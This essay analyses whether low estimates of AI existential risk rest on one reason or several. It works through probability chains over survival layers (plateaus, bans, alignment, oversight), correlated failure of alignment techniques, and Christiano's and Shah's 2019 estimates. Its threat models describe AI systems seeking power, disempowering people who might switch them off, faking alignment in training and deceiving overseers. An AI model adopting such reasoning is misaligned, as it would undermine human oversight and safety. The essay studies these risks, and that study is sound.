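# Whether optimism about AI risk rests on one decisive reason or on many weaker ones

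## One reason or several: the terms and the basic arithmetic

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss, caused by artificial intelligence. Experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of about a hundred. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and under 1% from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning. People whose estimates are low compared with those of people who warn of catastrophe are called both optimists and sceptics.

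An optimist can arrive at a low estimate of AI risk in two ways. They may be very sure of one premise that, if true, rules out every route to catastrophe. Or they may have several reasons, each fairly likely to be right but none decisive, that together make catastrophe unlikely. Both can lead to an estimate of 1%, so a reader cannot tell from the figure alone which kind of support it has.

### The case for catastrophe and four doubts about it

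*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise combines the claim that the systems will have goals that conflict with ours and the claim that the systems will prevail.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, lay out the steps, starting from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or pay for computing. People compete for the same resources and may try to correct the system or switch it off, which gives it a reason to disempower them. It might succeed because it is far more capable than any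 human, because such systems are easy to copy and so become very numerous, or because people hand it control of things like military drones. Developers might release it anyway, under pressure from competitors or because it seemed safe in testing.

An AI system's goals can conflict with human goals because alignment, the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, is imperfect. Developers mostly shape a system through training instead of writing its goals down. Bales and colleagues describe a program that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them, without ever winning the race. Another learned to gather shields against monsters and kept gathering them in places without monsters. These failures were small and occurred in toy settings, and part of the dispute is whether they would grow as systems become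 more capable.

A longer version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six steps and a date. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it, by 2070 powerful goal-directed systems will be feasible; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. A sceptic can stop the argument at any step. Four reasons for doing so recur most often:

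- AI may improve slowly, so that dangerous systems are far off, or gradually, meaning without large sudden jumps, which can still be fast in calendar time. Either way people would have a chance to notice each new danger while it is small and to correct it.
- Alignment may be easy. Thorstad points out that language models already show a good grasp of morality: GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused the suggestion of giving every living person tumours to speed up the research.
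- Institutions may adapt. Governments can keep dangerous systems off the market, and companies have a commercial motive to help, since a catastrophe would be bad for business.
- The pressure on AI systems to seek power may be weak. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

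Cappelen and colleagues think sceptics have been held to too low a standard. They argue that it is easy to call a story of destruction speculative, so sceptics should also have to say how humanity survives, and that story may be just as speculative. Whether this demand is fair depends on whether a sceptic's reason, if correct, shows that catastrophe will not happen or only that an argument for it fails.

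### Defeaters

Philosophers call most everyday reasoning defeasible, which means that it gives good support to a conclusion that later information could still overturn. A defeater is a consideration that, if true, removes the support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which he illustrates with swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. A black swan then found in Australia is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the conclusion is false.

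Now suppose that nobody has seen the black swan, but an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Simon, a reliable friend, says that Herbert is incompetent. This gives us no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert could be right by accident, but it means we can no longer rely on his report. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without settling whether the conclusion is true.

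Thorstad's argument about power-seeking is an undercutting one. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not show that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is the form of instrumental convergence those arguments need. If Thorstad is right, someone who feared catastrophe because of them should return to whatever probability the remaining evidence supports. That may be 1%, but Thorstad's argument alone does not establish that figure. A proof that no machine could ever outwit human beings, by contrast, would be evidence against catastrophe and would lower the estimate from wherever it stood.

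An undercutting defeater can also be partial. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may have little predictive value. We can't always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney adds that the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The doubt is therefore weakest for the systems that worry people most.

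A common-mode defeater is a single consideration that would block every route to catastrophe at once. The name echoes the engineering term "common-mode failure", in which one fault disables several safeguards together. A traveller might fear missing a flight because of traffic, a long security queue or a forgotten passport. News of a five-hour delay would remove the first two worries but not the third, while news of a cancellation would remove all three because there would be no flight to miss.

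The number of routes makes this demanding. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists five ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. In four of them a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, while in the fifth nobody does. Humanity has to avoid all five. A weak drive for power in AI systems would mainly help with the case where the AI itself intends to kill. Easy alignment would also leave a gap, because a system that faithfully does what its owner wants gives no protection when the owner is a terrorist. The best candidates for a common-mode defeater are a permanent scientific barrier and a lasting worldwide ban. Cappelen and colleagues define the scientific barrier strictly enough to exclude both rogue systems and systems that could help a terrorist group destroy humanity,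 so slow progress alone falls well short of it.

A load-bearing premise is one whose falsity would raise a low risk estimate by a large factor. It is easy to confuse with a common-mode defeater, which is defined by what it would do if true rather than by what would follow if it were false. Cancelling a flight blocks every way of missing it, so the cancellation is a common-mode defeater. But it isn't load-bearing for a traveller already at the gate with a passport, whose risk of missing the flight would be low without it.

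Reasons are independent when learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the others hold. Two alarm clocks are close to independent if one runs on batteries and the other on mains power, but not if both are plugged into the same socket, because a power cut would stop both.

### The removal test

To find out whether a premise is load-bearing, suppose it false, keep everything else that does not depend on it, and estimate the risk again. Write C for catastrophe and R for the reason under test. Either R is true or it is not, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the risk in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

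P(C) = P(R) P(C|R) + P(not R) P(C|not R)

P(C|R) is the probability of catastrophe if R is true, and P(C|not R) is the probability if R is false. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 1% but admits it would be 30% if R were false. Suppose also, in the optimist's favour, that R is a perfect common-mode defeater, so the risk is zero if R is true. The first term drops out, leaving 0.01 = P(not R) × 0.30. P(not R) is then about 3.3%, so R must be at least 96.7% probable. Any risk that remains when R is true raises this requirement. If that risk is 0.5%, R must be about 98.3% probable.

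How sure the optimist must be depends heavily on the answer to the "what if" question. With the estimate fixed at 1%, and no risk if R is true:

| Risk if R is false | Increase over 1% | Lowest probability R can have |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 times | 50% |
| 5% | 5 times | 80% |
| 10% | 10 times | 90% |
| 30% | 30 times | 96.7% |
| 60% | 60 times | 98.3% |

Optimism depends almost entirely on R in the bottom rows but hardly at all in the top row, where an optimist could be undecided about R.

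A second optimist also puts the risk at 1% and has three independent reasons. Any one of them would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and if all three fail, the risk is again 30%. If each reason is about 68% likely to hold, each is about 32% likely to fail, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.0098, or about 1%.

Both optimists put the risk at 1%, and both would put it at 30% if all their reasons failed. They differ in how much their estimates change when a critic refutes one reason. The optimist with one reason goes from 1% to 30%. The optimist with three goes from 1% to about 3% after losing one, just under 10% after losing two, and 30% after losing all three. Evidence that only weakens a reason also affects the first optimist more. If it lowers confidence in the single reason by about seven percentage points, from 96.7% to 90%, the estimate triples to 3%. The same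 drop for one of the three reasons raises the estimate from 1% to about 1.2%.

They also need different evidence. A probability of 96.7% means odds of 29 to 1, and few forecasts about a new technology justify that much confidence, especially since the odds must allow for an unnoticed mistake in the argument for R. Each of the three reasons needs odds of only about 2 to 1, but the optimist who relies on them also claims that each would suffice without the others and that they are independent. The risk estimate depends heavily on independence. If one common cause made all three hold or fail together, the same 68% would give a risk of nearly 10%.

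In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a castaway on a desert island will get home if either of two shipping companies sends a boat. If both do, it makes little difference which one gets the credit for the rescue. To estimate the castaway's chances beforehand, we need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. The removal test also needs a conditional probability of this kind, which is hard to estimate honestly. For example, someone who supposes that AI progress comes in sudden leaps cannot go on assuming that regulators will have ten years to respond. The more other assumptions have to change, the less obvious the new estimate becomes. In this debate, conditional probabilities are much rarer than overall ones.

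### Stated reasons, operative reasons and good reasons

People often confuse three questions about an optimist: which reasons the person gives, which ones affect their estimate of the risk, and which ones should affect it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides reasonable evidence on the first. The researchers used language models to extract guests' reasoning from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026. They found 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, on subjects including jobs, relationships and extinction. Only 118 of these (6.1%) had more than one chain of reasoning behind them. On existential risk, the most common optimistic chain, offered by ten speakers, was that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near term. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make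 it dangerous, because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals.

The 6.1% is a share of conclusions, not of guests, and one guest may draw several conclusions, each with its own chain. It therefore doesn't show that 94% of guests have only one reason. Interviews also encourage guests to present a clear line of argument rather than list every reason they have. Koçak and colleagues warn that what people say need not match the private reasoning that produced their opinion.

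LeCun is one of the exceptions. He gives three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. One of them holds that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulation as a spam filter screens out spam, that countermeasures have historically followed breakthroughs, and that new techniques spread too fast for any one actor to keep a lasting lead. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's and found seven points of conflict. Four of them would disappear if the two men agreed on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, so LeCun's estimate may depend less on several separate reasons than it appears to.

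Polls give a rougher picture. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online list of objections, asserts that many sceptics hold their view because of a single sub-issue, but gives no count. It cites a poll of the British public in which respondents who put the risk below 1% gave their reasons. Of these respondents, 34% did not believe AI would be able to defeat humanity, 35% did not believe it would want to, and 61% expected something else to destroy civilisation first. The shares add up to 130%, so some people gave more than one reason. The largest group combined a very low estimate of AI risk with a bleak view of the future.

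Among the 111 experts in Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. They answered before February 2025, and the share may well be smaller now. Another 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Respondents who believed AIs will be mere tools also tended to trust the off switch and to think catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation between opinions does not show whether the facts themselves depend on one another. People who trust the off switch may also have read little about the problem, and Field found that the least worried respondents knew the fewest safety concepts.

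Field also tried to change participants' minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article for comparison, and rated the same statements before and after. Opinions shifted too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. One explanation is that the objections people had ticked were not what kept their estimates low.

*Is That Your True Rejection?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives everyday examples of stated reasons that may not be the decisive ones. An investor turns down a young company and says that sales should be growing a little faster, or a customer says that the product lacks some feature. The founder may spend a year fixing the complaint and still be turned down, because it was never the deciding reason. A more innocent explanation is that the customer had three reasons and mentioned only the biggest. By the arithmetic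 above, an optimist with three reasons who loses one should end up at about 3%, which most people would still call low, and an onlooker could easily mistake that for stubbornness. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask people, before the evidence arrives, what their estimate would be if the stated reason turned out to be false.

Even a sincere answer to that question shows only what does move the person, not what should. Some sceptics doubt that machines could ever be conscious, and would raise their estimate of the risk if they came to believe otherwise. Their estimate probably should not depend on this doubt because, as Bales and colleagues point out, the argument for catastrophe does not assume conscious machines. It requires systems that pursue goals and are good at the things that bring power. People can also fail to respond to evidence that should move them. An optimist may concede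 that AI has improved faster than expected and leave the estimate unchanged. That is defensible if the optimism rested mostly on easy alignment and capable institutions, but hard to defend if slow progress was the only reason for it.

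## Multiplying four reasons for survival

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues build an estimate of the risk out of conditional probabilities, one for each way in which humanity might survive. They call these ways survival stories and treat them as layers of protection. The image comes from accident research, where the "Swiss cheese" model pictures safeguards as slices of cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Humanity survives as long as one of four layers holds:

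- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

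The layers do not correspond one to one to the four reasons that sceptics usually give. Easy alignment and weak pressure to seek power both belong to the alignment layer, since either could leave AI systems without a motive for destroying us. A sceptic who relies on both therefore has only one layer. Slow progress is not a layer, because it still ends with powerful systems. It can only make the layers more likely to hold, for instance by giving governments time to agree on a ban.

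### Surviving for thousands of years

The layers have to protect humanity for a few thousand years. Besides extinction, Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of autonomy as failures to survive. In near-extinction, the population shrinks drastically for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Cases in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives don't count.

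For both reasons, their numbers are not comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100. A constant risk of a little over 0.2% per century adds up to 6.25% over 3,000 years, so someone who gives the first figure for this century might agree with someone who gives the second for the whole period. But a person who thinks the danger will come early and then pass would put most of the 6.25% in the first century or two.

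The long period makes each layer harder to defend. Some researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AI as generally capable as people, or expect developers to run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter less over millennia than over decades. They add that a plateau at human level might come too late, because millions of AIs no smarter than people could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

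A ban would have to last just as long, even though every country and company would gain from breaking it. Accidents have sometimes turned people against a technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but none of the examples that Cappelen and colleagues found has held back a technology for close to a thousand years. A technology can also kill many people without being banned. The machines that cause air pollution remain legal, although it kills roughly seven million people a year.

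For the alignment layer to hold, it is enough that AI systems are indifferent to us and have no reason to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last. They argue that if a company built systems that flew off into space and left humanity alone, its engineers would try to build more useful ones, which would again have reasons to come into conflict with people. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that this does not show the conflict would be destructive.

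Even with oversight, small risks accumulate. Human supervisors make mistakes and shutdown switches can break. If the safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be 63%. Better AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind from time to time as new abilities appear. They also expect developers to use any success in controlling AI systems to build more powerful ones.

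### The chain of probabilities

Write T, C, A and O for the four layers in the order above, and D for the destruction of humanity in the broad sense. All four layers have to fail for D to happen, so:

P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each of which may be biased. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, we toss the second, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. For each coin, we need to know how likely it is to land tails if we get as far as tossing it.

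The paper applies the formula to five imaginary people. Each row of the table except the last gives the chance that a layer holds if all the layers above it have failed. The last row gives the resulting chance of destruction.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
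| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The alignment fan, for example, gives the four layers chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 60% of failing, which multiply to 21.6%. Multiplication turns moderate disagreements about each layer into a much larger disagreement about the overall risk. The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist, so the pessimist's estimate of the overall risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The pessimist puts survival at about 34% and the optimist puts it at 99.99%, which is only 2.9 times as high.

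Cappelen and colleagues make a second slip when they consider a person who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding. They put the resulting risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%. Reaching 24% would take a fifth layer. Neither slip affects their main argument.

The argument is that putting the risk below 5% requires a lot of confidence. Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save us. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep the overall risk under 5%, the optimist must put the risk in that case under 25%, so alignment or oversight must have more than a 75% chance of saving us. Cappelen and colleagues think this is strong confidence to place in layers with such serious problems, and they consider the strong optimist's estimates unreasonable.

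The arithmetic is correct, but 75% is the requirement for two layers together. An optimist can meet it by giving alignment a 50% chance and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails. Likewise, 80% for the plateaus requires only about 55% for each. Someone who gives every layer the same chance needs about 53% per layer to reach a risk of 5%, 68% to reach 1% and 82% to reach 0.1%. None of these figures is close to certainty, but four in a row are still hard to justify, because each has to hold over thousands of years and in a world where the earlier layers have already failed.

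Optimism of this kind also does fairly well in the removal test. If we assume there is no technical plateau, we divide the risk by the chance that this layer fails. The moderate optimist's estimate doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%. The strong optimist's estimate rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, so it depends heavily on the plateau, but most people would still call the new figure low.

### Oversight that depends on alignment

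Multiplying the four numbers is valid even if the layers are not independent, because the chance that any two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. But each number must then be estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers failed. Someone who has no idea whether alignment will work may write down 50% without imagining a world in which science met no barrier and every attempt at a ban failed. That is legitimate only if the earlier failures are not evidence about whether alignment will work. They probably are, because if the world could not agree on a ban, companies and countries are probably racing each other, which leaves less time for careful work on alignment.

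Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent", but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight partly overlap. Unreliable people and equipment make both more difficult, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and control.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, works out what one such connection does to the estimate of 6.25%. If powerful AI becomes widespread, people will probably use AI to watch over AI, and that helps only if the AI doing the watching is itself aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that do not. If alignment fails, the first kind fails with it. Someone with no information might give each kind half of the 50% that oversight had, which leaves 25% for the methods that can still work. The chance that oversight fails rises from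 50% to 75%, and the risk becomes:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

This is a 50% increase over 6.25%. Grossi calls it an increase of roughly 33%, which is the difference divided by the new figure instead of the old one.

Grossi makes a second correction by counting a successful worldwide ban as a third kind of oversight, since it is also a crude way of keeping dangerous systems under control. By the last layer, both the ban and alignment have failed. Only one of the three kinds of oversight is left, with a third of the original 50% chance of success, or about 16.7%. Oversight now fails with a probability of 83.3%, and the risk is about 10.4%.

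Grossi's own assumptions may imply an even higher risk. Grossi supposes that aligned AI would guarantee oversight, so the oversight methods that rely on it succeed exactly when alignment does. Alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of success, so the cases where alignment succeeds account for all the cases where oversight does. If alignment failed, oversight would always fail too, and the risk would be 12.5%. The moderate optimist's estimate can't rise above this through changes to the last layer alone, since a layer can do no worse than fail every time.

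Cappelen and colleagues could answer that their 50% was a conditional probability from the start. Anyone who arrived at it by imagining powerful, misaligned AI and asking whether people could still keep it in check has nothing to correct. That is right, but then the 50% is a substantive judgment about a very difficult situation. Grossi's calculation shows that ignorance alone does not lead to that figure, because the answer changes with the way we divide up the possibilities. (Grossi acknowledges that giving equal chances to possibilities about which we know nothing is a controversial principle.)

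The same connection raises the strong optimist's estimate by a much larger factor. Suppose half of the strong optimist's 90% for oversight came from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment failed, that 90% would fall to 45%, and the overall risk would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.055%. That is five and a half times the original 0.01%, whereas the moderate optimist's estimate rose by only half. Very low estimates therefore depend more on whether the layers are separate, although this optimist's estimate would still be very low.

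An attempt to build one layer can also damage the next. In a scenario Grossi describes, an AI accident alarms the public, governments try to stop AI development, and research loses funding. A powerful AI appears anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. People understand it less well than they would have if research had continued, so their methods of oversight are out of date. Grossi adds that the AI might learn from the records that humanity had tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that we are a threat. The chain uses a single number for alignment once the ban layer has failed, whether nobody tried to ban AI or a ban collapsed. Those two cases could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

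### Shared weaknesses within a single layer

Similar questions arise inside the alignment layer, because developers have several alignment techniques and hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten techniques fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 10%, the same as for one technique. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing would then be better than all ten.

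Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, to see which case is closer to reality. The conditions include a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, a system learning early in training to pretend to be aligned, and a system behaving well in training but applying the wrong lesson in new situations.

The techniques that are cheap and easy to use share almost all of these weaknesses. One trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings by an AI that follows written principles, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a more capable system. They share weaknesses because in all three, developers first train a model on a very large amount of data and then adjust its behavior using feedback. All three also work better if judging an answer is easier than producing it, which may stop being true once AI systems know much more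 than their judges.

Techniques with different weaknesses tend to have greater drawbacks for developers. Scientist AI, for instance, is a proposed system that explains what it observes and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai think it avoids most of the seven conditions. They also expect it to be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Combining two techniques with complementary weaknesses would have smaller drawbacks. In the first, two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. In the second, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and modify them. Together these would avoid almost all the conditions, if developers can use both on the same system.

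These conclusions are tentative. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reasoned from the published literature without running experiments. They considered only ways of training and designing systems, not ways of monitoring finished ones. We also can't infer from a shared weakness how strongly the failures are correlated, so the comparison gives no number to put into the formula. But it gives optimists a reason not to become more confident in alignment just because there are many techniques. If the techniques that are easy to adopt would all fail in the same circumstances, adding another of the same kind makes the layer as a whole little more reliable.

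### Ways of surviving that are not on the list

Dependence between layers makes the true risk higher than a careless calculation suggests. Dung objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that an incomplete list of layers has the opposite effect. If humanity could survive in some way that the four stories leave out, the failure of all four would not mean destruction, so the product is only an upper bound on the risk.

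Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned and some entirely beyond human control. No plateau has occurred, alignment has failed, and people cannot detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity survives anyway, because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar power. Similarly, Dung argues, no human has yet destroyed humanity because no individual is capable of it and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

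Cappelen and colleagues mention stable conflict among AI systems as a borderline case of oversight. Dung replies that the important question is whether people had this case in mind when they estimated the chance that oversight would work, and that how it is classified matters little. If they were thinking only of human supervisors and shutdown switches, their estimate was too low, even if the definition of oversight also covers rival AIs.

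Dung objects to adding a fifth layer called "other survival stories" because nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Grossi illustrates the problem with numbers. If the extra layer has a 50% chance of holding, the risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If we then discover that the layer consists of four separate stories and give each of them 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%, even though we have learned only that there are more possibilities to which we can assign the same arbitrary figure.

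Dung's solution is to estimate the risk from both directions. The older method, which Carlsmith used, multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one particular way AI could destroy humanity. It misses any form of destruction that nobody has thought of, so it gives a lower bound. With both methods, we could put the risk within a range. If the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

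In their reply of December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle that their result is an upper bound, and they are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story. They are less sure that such a world would be safe. If its AIs bargained, the aligned ones might secure a share of resources that humanity could live on. But the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy us even with aligned ones present. The aligned AIs might also be weaker, if making a system safe reduces its abilities.

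The reply also broadens oversight to include using weaker, trusted AIs to check stronger ones. This makes the list more complete but brings back Grossi's problem. The AIs doing the checking have to be aligned, so this kind of oversight helps least when alignment has failed and oversight is the only layer left.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unknown ways of surviving make much difference. Suppose you want to estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. Your estimate will be fairly reliable even though the friend might stay away for a reason you have not considered, because you know what usually keeps people from parties. Cappelen and colleagues think that their four stories likewise cover most of the plausible ways for humanity to survive.

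The comparison is weaker than it looks, because our confidence about parties comes from having seen many people miss them, and nobody has seen whether a civilization survives the arrival of superhuman AI. The arithmetic does give the paper's conclusion some support, since an extra layer reduces the risk only in proportion to its chance of holding when all the others have failed. A fifth layer with a 10% chance of holding would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 5.6%. Lowering it to 1% would require the unlisted ways of surviving to have a combined chance of 84%.

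## Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah in 2019

The five people in Cappelen and colleagues' table and their numbers are imaginary. Real optimists seldom attach a probability to each of their reasons, but the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah came close. The research group AI Impacts interviewed them a week apart in August 2019, in a series that included five relatively optimistic researchers. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes the series. Both men put the risk at about 10%, which was optimistic among people who work on the problem, though Christiano thought his figure was higher than almost everyone else's in the world.

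### Christiano's saving throws

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that our failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. This is a share of value, not a probability of extinction, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both count as 10%. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he confirmed that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost.

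The 10% covers only one kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. It leaves out most other AI risks that people worry about, as well as the possibility that a well-behaved AI later builds a dangerous successor, which Christiano considered a problem for that AI to solve. He said that he had made the number up and would give different numbers in a second interview.

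He started from a low estimate of the risk and asked how far the arguments for danger should raise it. He reasoned that few things can destroy a tenth of the future's value, since a hundred independent dangers of that size would leave almost none of it (about 0.003%). He also expected developers to try to build AI that does what they want. The first point limits how many such dangers there can be but doesn't show whether AI is one of them, so it is weaker than it sounds.

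Christiano then listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a roll of the dice that lets a character escape harm. There were five:

- There may be no real problem. Christiano put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that none does.
- If there is a problem, people may be able to cope with it just by trying.
- Researchers may solve it on paper in advance. He gave this at least one chance in three.
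- If nobody solves it, people may choose not to build AIs that would destroy everything they value.
- Even an unaligned AI may turn out not to be so bad. He said that this one did little of the work.

Arriving at 10% does not take much confidence in any one of these. Three independent saving throws with a 54% chance of success each would be enough, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is 0.097. Five would need only about 37% each. We can also start from the two probabilities Christiano supplied. If the chance of a solution on paper is one in three even when the problem is real, both of these saving throws fail with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. There would then need to be about a 77% chance that at least one of the other three succeeds to bring the loss down to 10%.

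An estimate of this kind holds up well in the removal test. Removing one of three equal saving throws raises the expected loss from 10% to 21%, and removing one of five raises it to 16%.

Christiano himself pointed out that the saving throws are not independent. An incompetent civilization is more likely to fail both at solving the problem and at agreeing not to build dangerous systems. But he thought the saving throws can also help one another, which multiplying their probabilities doesn't capture. A half-finished theory might make a moderately hard problem easy enough to handle by trial and error, although neither the theory nor trial and error would have been enough alone.

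One of the interviewers then gave Christiano something close to a removal test, asking what he would think if AI built with techniques like today's were nearly impossible to align. Christiano answered that this would be pretty bad, but that he would still be less pessimistic than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expected disaster, because people might not build such systems. He would come close to MIRI's view only if it were also true that nobody could explain the difficulty more convincingly than MIRI already had. A clear demonstration that alignment will fail would give everyone a reason to stop, so the failure of one saving throw could make another more likely to succeed. In the chain of four layers, by contrast, each failure was mostly a bad sign for the remaining layers.

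### Shah's estimate and discontinuous progress

Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who worry about humanity's long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. His estimate covered only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, so the remaining 10% excludes terrorists' use of AI and wars that AI makes worse.

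Shah's main reason for optimism was that if AI develops gradually, systems will fail in minor ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers will correct the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. He also thought that an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to wipe them out, and he would be very surprised if nobody had already caught an earlier, weaker system deceiving people.

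He expected developers to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also thought that as long as progress is gradual, a small lead over a rival brings only a little more power.

Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improve. Concepts such as objects, causes and deception are useful for predicting the world, so a capable system will probably learn them. Researchers might then be able to find the part of a network that responds when one person is trying to deceive another. Shah called this an intuition and hoped to have an argument for it within a year.

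Shah's last reason concerned the classic arguments for catastrophe, many of which treat an AI as a goal plus a separate intelligence that can serve any goal. He thought systems trained with current methods follow a jumble of learned rules of thumb and, like people, would not pursue power and resources as single-mindedly as those arguments suggest. He said this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for danger, which makes it an undercutting defeater.

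Researchers often call gradual progress "slow takeoff", but Shah objected that gradual progress can also be fast. He gave a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities in general within two decades. He called progress gradual if an AI twice as capable as a human is followed by one three times as capable, and then one four times. If progress were discontinuous, the AI twice as capable as a human might be the best for a few months until someone deploys one 10,000 times as capable.

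Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He trusted this number less than his others because he could not picture such a world clearly.

The two estimates restrict what else he could consistently believe. Write d for the probability of discontinuous progress and g for the risk if progress is gradual. Then, as in the removal test:

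0.10 = d × 0.70 + (1 − d) × g

Shah did not give a figure for d, but it can be at most one in seven because g cannot be negative. The higher d is, the safer a gradual world has to be.

| Chance of discontinuous progress | Contribution to the 10% risk | Risk if progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 10% |
| 5% | 3.5 points | 6.8% |
| 10% | 7 points | 3.3% |
| 14.3% | 10 points | 0% |

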